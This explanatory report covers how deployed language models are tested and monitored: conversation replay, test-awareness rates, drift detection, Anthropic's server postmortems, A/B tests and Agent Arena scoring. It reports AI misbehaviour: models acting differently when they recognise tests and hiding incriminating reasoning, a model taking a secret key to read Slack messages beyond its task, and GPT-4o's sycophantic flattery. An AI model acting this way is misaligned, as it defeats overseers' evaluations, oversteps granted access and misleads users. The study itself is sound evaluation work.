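Probably no one would have written a test for calculator hacking in advance. Replaying conversations from an older model could still reveal it, because ordinary requests were enough to make GPT-5.1 do it. But OpenAI already knew about the behaviour when it ran this audit, and it was fairly common. This one success shows that the audit can find a new problem, but not how many it would miss.

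For GPT-5.4, the team registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, or 20 in the sample of 700,000. An audit of the real conversations found none. This result assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times.

### Tests that models recognise

Replay runs the new model on a random sample of real conversations, so its rate of misbehaviour in the sample is a forecast of its rate in production. Hand-written tests can't give this forecast on their own, because they don't show how often users make each kind of request.

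Real conversations also look less like a test. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and the results then don't show how it behaves in use. Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's work and asked whether each record came from real use or a test. They also had a model search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how somebody might be grading or overseeing it.

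| | Real use | Replay | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Metagaming in the reasoning | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The other tests ranged from competition mathematics to scenarios designed to tempt a model into cheating. Many were easy to recognize as tests because, for example, they posed an exam-style question or asked for a file called "solution.py". A better-disguised test might do well too. OpenAI notes that many of its older tests also come from real traffic and aren't easy to recognize, so the benefit comes from using real conversations, whether or not the sample is random.

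Newer results are less reassuring. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed its own employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Several models produced the original records, so part of the gap between those records and the replays may come from differences in how readily models mention tests.

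OpenAI also compared the two models on only the tasks where neither had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations. This check can't exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which weakens the check.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same difficulty with its own scenarios. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

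### Replaying an agent's work

Replay is harder when the model can take actions. If the retailer gave a new model its real refund function during a replay, the model could issue real refunds for orders that staff had settled weeks ago, but without the function it couldn't handle refund requests.

OpenAI addresses this by having another model simulate the tools. When the new model runs a command or looks something up, the simulator generates a plausible result. The researchers give the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to some network services. If the new model makes the same request as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. The more the new model's actions differ from the old one's, the more the simulator has to make up.

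Williams and colleagues tested the realism of the simulations by showing a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asking which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would be wrong half the time. On coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, adding all the extra information raised the judge's error rate from 11.6% to 49.5%. The rate was 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but the judge was also a newer model and may have been better at detecting simulations.

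The Astra replay covered 54,218 tasks. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's replies as serious violations, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. A serious violation is an action that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access key from the service's settings and used it to read messages on Slack. Astra searched for credentials more often than its predecessor, despite the overall improvement. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because its employees' work differs from its customers'.

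### Rare failures and missing conversations

In OpenAI's experiments, the method couldn't measure anything that happened less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The retailer has far fewer conversations to replay, so it could miss failures that are much more common. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimated rates to account for it. That would help with rare situations, but not with dangers that only arise when a model gets a new ability or tool.

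Each replay also stops after one reply. Suppose the retailer's new model asks for a photograph of the damage before it approves a refund. The replay shows the request, but not whether customers send the photograph or give up. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts. But OpenAI's graders look for misbehaviour in a single reply, while the retailer wants to know whether the customer's problem gets solved, which may depend on the whole conversation.

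The mix of requests also changes. People may bring harder work to a more capable model, and holidays or news events affect what they ask. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations instead of drawing from a longer period.

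Privacy rules limit which conversations a company can replay. The ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts, and all use through the programming interface that other companies build on. A customer-service system like the retailer's would normally use that interface, so OpenAI's published rates are of little use for predicting its failures. Removing personal details can also distort the results. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it believed this step was causing false alarms in the category for fabricated facts.

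Finally, OpenAI is measuring its own product: it chose the categories, holds the conversations, and uses one of its own models as the grader. The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so comparing them doesn't reveal errors that affect both equally. If the grader misses half of all lies before and after the release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. False alarms also matter at rates this low, since wrongly flagging one good reply in 10,000 adds 10 per 100,000, more than the whole observed rate in several categories. As with any model grader, checking a sample by hand can correct for both problems. OpenAI deserves credit for registering its forecasts and publishing corrections that weakened its results, but outsiders still can't repeat the study.

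### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can forecast a new model's failures by replaying WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT's models and agreed to have their chats published. OpenAI's staff tested how well this would work, since only they could compare the forecasts with private data.

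Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. So a WildChat forecast of 1 in 10,000 would typically mean a real rate of about 1 in 4,100 or 1 in 24,400. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the dishonesty-type categories from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

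*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies at about the same rate as in real use, although the conversations were at least 18 months older than the model. Errors varied widely, however, with 95% of forecasts falling within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. In the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. WildChat contains little agent work. Users wrote at most two messages in about two thirds of the sampled conversations, and 3% of the conversations contained only a greeting.

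Companies can't share their private conversations, but researchers can use public ones to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to classify each reply as misaligned or not. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-risk scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure whether this is because everyday chats reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high or because Petri's overall scores largely reflect everyday failures.

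They also warn that the OpenAI model used as a judge may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge, o3, ranked the models in almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. They had no private data to check the results for other companies' models, so it is unclear whether WildChat predicts those models' behaviour in use as well as it predicts ChatGPT's.

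## Detecting when a system in use gets worse

Replaying old conversations helps a company decide whether to switch to a new model. After the switch, the system can still get worse, even if nobody at the company changes anything. Suppose the furniture retailer's assistant handles 80% of requests correctly in March and 77% in April. Its servers reply as quickly as before and report no errors, so the engineers' usual dashboard doesn't show the drop.

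Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a notice on the company's status page, shows what such dashboards measure. The "degraded performance" in the title refers to requests that returned errors, not to worse answers. Software can count these errors automatically, but it counts a polite reply with the wrong refund amount as a success. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, call problems of this kind silent failures.

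### Five causes and their signals

| What changed | Example | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The vendor substitutes a newer or compressed model | The same prompts, sent directly to the model, get different answers |
| The servers | Some requests reach badly configured machines | The same model does worse on some machines or at some hours |
| Instructions or defaults | The product team tells the model to keep answers short | The whole product does worse, but the model on its own does not |
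| Tools | The bookings database renames a field | Tool calls fail or repeat more often |
| Users' requests | More customers pay by gift card after Christmas | Scores on a fixed test stay level while live results fall |

To use these signals, the retailer needs both a fixed test and a graded random sample of live requests. If only the live results fall, it should compare success rates over time within each type of request. A rise in gift-card orders lowers Harbour's overall success rate, but not its rate on any one type of request. A renamed database field would lower the rate for every type of request that uses the database.

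Hospitals used to assume that their AI models would get worse, because a model trained to predict sepsis from one group of patients fits later patients less well. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that this assumption doesn't apply to language models, which aren't trained for one task on one population. They still expect language models to behave differently with different groups of people, in ways that are hard to predict. So a hospital or retailer can't plan its checks around a steady decline.

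### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

In early August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the company's servers.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The system also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

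An average score is a poor way to detect misrouted requests. If a misrouted request is 20 percentage points more likely to fail, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall success rate by only 0.16 points, while misrouting 16% lowers it by 3.2 points. A test that runs on a correctly configured server would show no drop.

The second fault began on 25 August with a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The software sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that almost never belong in the text. Some answers to English questions had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the configuration change on 2 September.

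The third fault came from new code for choosing the next token, also deployed by Anthropic in late August. A model gives every possible token a probability, and the software then picks from the most likely ones, which Anthropic found with an approximate method to save time. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results and drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the bug until the new code removed it. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, then switched to an exact method.

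Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and releases to small groups of users, but it was users' reports that led it to open an investigation in late August. The company says the benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy tests. The symptoms differed between platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

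Afterwards Anthropic wrote tests that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use, and it added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment.

### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next decline came from the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, blames three changes:

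| Change | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April |

None of the problems that made Claude Code worse affected customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API, so a daily test of the API would have shown no change.

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Opus 4.6's default effort to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The tests had detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind.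 It restored the higher setting after they complained.

The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing work saved from earlier turns, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

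This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's employees. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed Claude's reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, the reviewer found the bug with Claude Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. A jump in the cost of resumed sessions might have been an earlier warning, since cost can be measured without judging the answers.

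The third change added an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A team that runs many tests will sometimes see a drop by chance, and Anthropic doesn't say how large that test was. But chance is less likely to produce the same drop in two models.

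Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. It also promised to release riskier changes gradually, after a waiting period, and to have more employees use the exact version customers get.

In both years the company had trouble telling the first complaints from ordinary grumbling. The study of "both are bad" votes on Arena found that complaints can also rise when nothing has changed, so a team needs measurements that don't depend on users' moods.

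### Asking the same questions every day

The most direct method is to ask the system the same questions regularly and track its score. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) does this with just over 100 questions, such as naming a bird in a photograph, decoding a word or finding a route on a transit map. A program marks an answer right only if it matches the key exactly. A run on all 16 models costs about $50 and takes up to an hour. Even at that price, the researchers test several of the most expensive models less than once a day.

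In late August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, and which one scored higher varied from test to test. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues treat such changes as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release. But chance could explain them, because each model gets only one attempt at each question. Suppose a model always gets the same result on 84 of 105 questions and has an even chance of passing each of the other 21. Its scores on two days would typically differ by about three percentage points, even if the model hadn't changed.

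Their most interesting result has the same weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing is consistent with the change making the model worse, but a small drop in one test is weak evidence that it did. Running the test several times a day would give stronger evidence but cost several times as much.

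Exact matching also combines two kinds of decline, getting more answers wrong and following the required format less often. A model that names the right bird but adds an explanation is marked wrong. The added explanation matters to a retailer whose software has to read the answer, but somebody who only wants to know the bird would hardly notice it.

### Comparing versions on the same cases

How many cases would the retailer need to detect a fall from 80% to 77%? If it grades one random sample for each version of the system, the number needed in each sample is

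n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.177) / 0.0009, or about 2,900 cases per version.

Much of the uncertainty comes from luck in which requests end up in each sample. The retailer can remove it by giving both versions the same cases. Cases that both get right or both get wrong then say nothing about which is better, and the number needed depends on d, the share of cases on which the versions disagree:

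n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the old and new versions disagree on 6% of cases, the retailer needs about 520 cases. It would expect about 31 disagreements, with the old version right in about 23 and the new one in about 8. If the versions were equally good, each would have an even chance of being right in any disagreement, and the old version would be right in 23 or more of the 31 only about 0.5% of the time.

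The psychologist Quinn McNemar published this kind of test in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon adapted it in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (2026) to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. The number of cases needed depends on how often the two versions disagree. With 20% disagreement, the retailer would need about 1,700 cases. It would also need the old version's saved answers or the ability to run that version again.

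A model's results can change between runs without the model getting worse. Kübler and colleagues ran a small Llama model twice on 25,282 questions, with the same settings and no deliberate randomness, and 1.3% of the results switched between right and wrong. Using different software or chips changed up to 2.8% of them. This happens because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on details such as which other requests the server handles at the same time. Right answers became wrong about as often as wrong answers became right, so the test correctly reported no decline.

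The test did raise an alarm when Kübler and colleagues stored part of the model's working data less precisely and accuracy fell by 0.79 points. A difference that large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.00002). The test also flagged a fall of 0.29 points in a larger Llama model, but they overstate this result by calling it a confident detection. The p-value was 0.025, and they raised an alarm if any of three tests gave a p-value below 0.05, which can produce false alarms up to 15% of the time.

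Running the same model file in different software can help show whether a fault is in the weights or the software. In one test, a compressed version of the larger model scored 18%, compared with 57% for the original. The compressed file did much better in a spot check with different software, so the researchers suspect a bug in the first program.

They also suggest shortening tests by dropping questions whose result never changes. In ten slightly randomised runs on a set of 12,032 questions, the model got 5,604 either right every time or wrong every time. Removing these cut the test by almost half but kept 86% to 89% of the questions on which compressed versions disagreed with the original. This is sensible for finding small, scattered losses, but it is riskier for the retailer, because a new fault could break a kind of request that the system has always handled correctly. The retailer should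 keep some of the questions that the system always gets right.

### Tracking the probability of one token

A company that runs such a test every day at the 5% level would get about 18 false alarms a year even if the system never changed, and would pay for 520 answers a day. A much cheaper check can show when the full test is worth running.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some vendors provide. These probabilities vary a little between requests, so the researchers average them over 24 hourly requests and compare the result with the average for the previous 24. They report a change only if the difference is large and at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average difference.

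In the first test, on 290 deliberately altered copies of five small models, the method often detected a single step of extra training. The table compares its accuracy with that of two alternatives. An accuracy of 1 means altered models always got a higher score for change than unaltered ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
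| Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the new method's clear advantage over the algebra test is its lower price. Chauvin and colleagues mention an earlier project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

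They then checked 189 endpoints (the addresses at which vendors offer particular models) from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two refused to give details, although one said it makes changes regularly. So there are no confirmed changes to check the field results against.

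A detected change also doesn't show whether answers got better, got worse or stayed equally good. The method can't distinguish a new model from new chips. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the list of tokens. A retailer that gets an alarm still has to run its own paired test to find out whether refunds are affected.

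A system can also change without setting off an alarm. When Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of requests, 24 checks a day would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, far too rarely to change a daily average. A change that only shortens answers might not affect the first token, so a test that checks only that token could miss it. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many vendors, returned probabilities.

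*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the answer. It looks for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With randomness turned off, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change in the weights can make it always give the same one. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. A public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint a year. In a wider search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found no suitable prompt for about a fifth.

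### One model from several companies

Many companies can rent out access to the same open-weight model, and the service they provide can change even though the original file never does. In the four-month study, 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI, which mostly serves its own closed models, had none. These counts are too small to rank providers reliably (Fireworks had nine changes in all).

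*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that serve the same version of Kimi K2. Its monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours and converts each answer into a list of numbers. It measures how far the new answers are from an earlier set, relative to the spread within each set. It limits false alarms by adding up evidence across checks over time.

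The monitor was tested on a self-hosted server by changing the model, its version, the software, the compression and the amount of randomness. It detected every change at the next hourly check except a slight reduction in randomness, which took 18 checks.

In November 2025 the monitor reported a change at nearly every check of Kimi K2 on DeepInfra, and none on the servers of Moonshot, the model's developer. In December it reported a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. Answers differed enough between providers that the researchers could tell which provider had produced a given set.

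Leshin and colleagues measured stability, not correctness, so frequent changes at DeepInfra don't mean that its answers were worse. A provider that spreads requests over several kinds of hardware could trigger alarms constantly while quality stays the same. The retailer should test the model at the provider that will serve it, and repeat the test before moving to a cheaper provider.

### Obstacles to monitoring live use

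All of these methods use prompts that the tester chose. Watching real conversations would also catch problems with new kinds of request, but it is harder.

Privacy rules are one reason faults are hard to investigate. During the 2025 faults, Anthropic's rules limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't reported, so the engineers often couldn't examine the answers that had gone wrong. Similarly, a retailer that deletes customers' messages after a week can't read the earliest affected ones when it investigates a fault that began a month ago.

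Live requests also arrive without a correct answer. A model can grade the system's responses, with a correction for its own mistakes, but the grader may change too. If its vendor updates it in April and it becomes stricter, the retailer's system will appear to have got worse when it hasn't. The retailer can check for this by having the grader mark the same March conversations again and comparing the new verdicts with the old ones.

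Some outcomes arrive late. Suppose customers take a month to notice that a refund hasn't reached their bank. Complaints about a fault that begins on 1 April then appear in May, after the system has handled another 10,000 requests. In the meantime, April looks better than March because fewer of its customers have had time to complain. The retailer has to compare complaints over the same period after each request, for example the first 30 days.

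Rare errors take a long time to stand out in any one task. Kellogg and colleagues suggest pooling tasks that use the same ability of the same model. In their invented example, a hospital uses a model for three kinds of summary, and the model occasionally leaves something out of each kind. It does this when its input is too long, but the pattern shows only in the combined figures. Suppose each task produces 400 summaries a week and errors double from 1% to 2%. One task then has eight errors instead of four. At the old error rate, a count that high would occur by chance in about one week in 20. All three tasks together have 24 errors instead of 12, which would occur by chance in about one week in 700.

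The cause of a decline is harder to find when vendors don't announce changes to their models. Kellogg and colleagues note that a hospital may not know when a vendor has updated a model's weights, and they recommend that anyone who finds a weakness in one model also check related models. The retailer can at least keep dated records of its own changes to instructions, tools and settings. If quality falls on a day when it changed nothing, it has a reason to ask the vendor whether the model changed.

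There is also little evidence about which monitoring methods work. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources presented a method or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine had evaluated it in live production. Most of the evidence on generative AI is practitioners' reports and vendors' claims. None of the sources covered a whole system from incoming data to business results, so a retailer that buys a monitoring tool will probably have to trace some faults by hand.

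## Learning from users: feedback, live experiments and outcome trials

Monitoring can show the furniture retailer that its assistant got worse in April, but not whether another version would do better. The retailer can find that out most directly by giving each version to some customers and comparing the results. It first has to decide which results to compare.

### The signals that users leave

Many customers never say what they think of an answer, but most of them leave some trace of how the conversation went:

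| Signal | Usual meaning | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, such as a thumbs-up | The customer liked the answer | Many people never click, and those who do may not be typical |
| Complaint | The customer noticed a problem | Nobody complains about an error they haven't noticed |
| Correction | The assistant misunderstood | The customer may have changed their mind |
| Accepted work, such as a downloaded file | The work was worth keeping | The customer may not have checked it |
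| Abandoned conversation | The customer gave up | The customer may have got the answer and left |

The length of a conversation is even harder to interpret. Arena now also lets visitors give whole jobs to agents. When it launched its agent ranking in June 2026, it noted that some models need more turns to satisfy the user. In August it added that people spend longer with some models because they find them more engaging. If the retailer's customers start sending more messages, they may be finding the assistant more engaging or needing more turns to get what they want.

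### Comparing two versions at random

If the retailer switched everyone to a new version in April and compared April with March, it couldn't separate the effect of the new version from the effects of Easter, a sale or a rise in gift-card orders. An A/B test avoids this by assigning customers to the two versions at random during the same weeks, so anything else that happens in those weeks affects both groups about equally.

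Suppose 5,000 customers get the old version and 5,000 get the new one. Within two weeks, 400 of the first group (8%) and 325 of the second (6.5%) contact the shop again about the same refund. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92/5,000 + 0.065 × 0.935/5,000) ≈ 1.0 point

The new version probably prevents between 0.5 and 2.5 repeat contacts per 100 customers. The retailer should assign each customer, rather than each message, to one version. If a conversation switched between versions, nobody could tell which one caused the second phone call.

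The choice of signal largely determines how long the test takes. As with graded samples, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 ratings for each version. If only 5% of customers leave a rating, each version needs 58,000 customers, or almost a year of traffic. The shop records repeat contacts for every customer, so collecting the same number of results would take less than three weeks, plus the two-week wait.

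Most companies have too little traffic to detect changes in rare errors with a live experiment. To show that a new version halves the rate of misdirected refunds, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, the retailer would need about 47,000 customers per version, which is more than nine months of traffic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-run A/B test can still lead to a bad decision if it measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

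OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

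Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No tester explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and launched the update.

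By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test may well have been accurate, since users probably did like the new model. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model on thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. The retailer could make the same mistake if it relied on ratings, because an assistant that offered $50 to every customer who sounded annoyed would get excellent ratings while losing money that showed up only in the accounts.

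The timing of feedback also mattered. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for a bad business plan may click thumbs-up right away and regret the plan months later.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would announce even small updates and let volunteers try some models early. The biggest change is that OpenAI can now block a release over problems with a model's behaviour based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B test looks good.

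That is a reasonable response, but it is based on a single launch in which the testers happened to be right. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their doubts should get. A direct test for sycophancy is more dependable, though such tests work only for faults that somebody has already identified.

### How Agent Arena turns sessions into scores

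Agent Arena, which Arena opened in June 2026, is a much larger experiment on users' reactions. Visitors bring their own jobs, and Arena picks a model at random for each session. In one week it counted 160,480 tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research and planning. Visitors don't compare two answers. Arena instead searches the record of each session for signs of success or failure. At launch it used five:

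| Signal | How Arena scored it at launch |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" during a task |
| Praise vs. complaint | A success if messages of praise outnumber complaints |
| Steerability | After a correction, whether the user accepts the agent's fix |
| Bash recovery | After a failed command, how many more the agent needs before one works, with a penalty for giving up |
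| Tool hallucination | A failure if the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist |

(Bash is a common program for typing commands to a computer.)

For each signal, Arena estimates how much a model improves the result compared with a model picked at random:

effect of model a = E[Y | a] − (1/M) × Σ E[Y | b]

Here Y is the result of a session, E[Y | a] is its average when model a does the work, M is the number of models, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose three models succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of sessions. Their average is 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. These differences can fairly be called effects of the model because models are assigned at random. If users chose the model, people with hard tasks might pick the strongest one and make it look worse.

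The second half of the formula gives every model equal weight, but some models may appear more often than others. If the best of the three gets 800 of 1,000 sessions and the others get 100 each, the unweighted average over all sessions is 67%, and the best model seems to be only 3 points above it. Arena corrects for this by weighting the sessions. The standard weight for a session is its model's share in the baseline (one third) divided by that model's share of the actual sessions. A session with the best model then counts as 0.42 and a session with either of the others as 3.33, which brings the average back to 60%.

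Arena's estimator is also "self-normalised", meaning that it divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions. This corrects for chance differences in how many sessions each model gets. Suppose the second model happens to get 120 sessions instead of the expected 100, and succeeds in 72 of them. Dividing 72 by the expected 100 would give a success rate of 72%, while dividing by the actual 120 gives the correct 60%. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, because models and tasks change, and publishes a 95% confidence interval for every estimate.

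Finally, Arena averages a model's effects across the signals. On 13 August, Arena (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first among 49 models, with a "net improvement" of 12.19%. The average combines clicks, compliments and the number of commands an agent needed to recover from an error, so it has no natural unit, and the figure doesn't mean that Claude Opus 5 completed 12% more tasks.

The same design can measure other parts of an agent, such as its tools or instructions, if Arena also picks those at random. The launch ranking covered only the main model. The retailer could similarly test two models and two sets of instructions on the same customers, choosing each independently. It should also examine each of the four combinations, because if new instructions help one model and harm the other by the same amount, their average effect is zero. OpenAI's sycophantic update is an example of why combinations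 need checking, since its changes had looked fine individually.

### Three revisions in two months

Arena had to repair two of its signals in the autumn. The first was steerability, which counted only the turns after a user had corrected the agent, so it ignored how often the agent made mistakes. Over 1,000 sessions, a careful model that makes 50 mistakes and fixes 30 of them when corrected would score 60%. A careless model that makes 400 and fixes 320 would score 80%, even though it leaves 80 mistakes unfixed and the careful one leaves only 20.

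Random assignment doesn't protect against this. It makes the two models' sessions comparable as a whole, but not the subset in which something went wrong, because the model affects which sessions those are. On 30 September, Arena began scoring every turn it could judge, so that getting things right the first time counts toward a model's score.

Bash recovery had the same flaw, since an agent that never made an error got no credit. Its rules for spotting failures also sometimes flagged a search that correctly found nothing, and any later command that worked counted as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the original error. On 12 October Arena replaced the signal with "bash reliability", which measures failures per command and uses a model grader to identify them. Many models' scores shifted, so part of the earlier ranking had come from the scoring rule.

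The largest revision followed on 18 November. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Arena's announcements, the overall score became the Agent Arena Index, based on more than 10.9 million sessions. Arena also added six narrower indexes, for office work, coding, chat, task outcomes, tool use and steering. The old formula compared each model with the average of all the models, so a model's score could fall just because a stronger one was added. If a fourth model with a 90% success rate joins the three in the earlier example, the average rises from 60% to 67.5% and the score of the best of the original three drops from +10 to +2.5. Arena now compares models with a set of established ones, so new models no longer have this effect.

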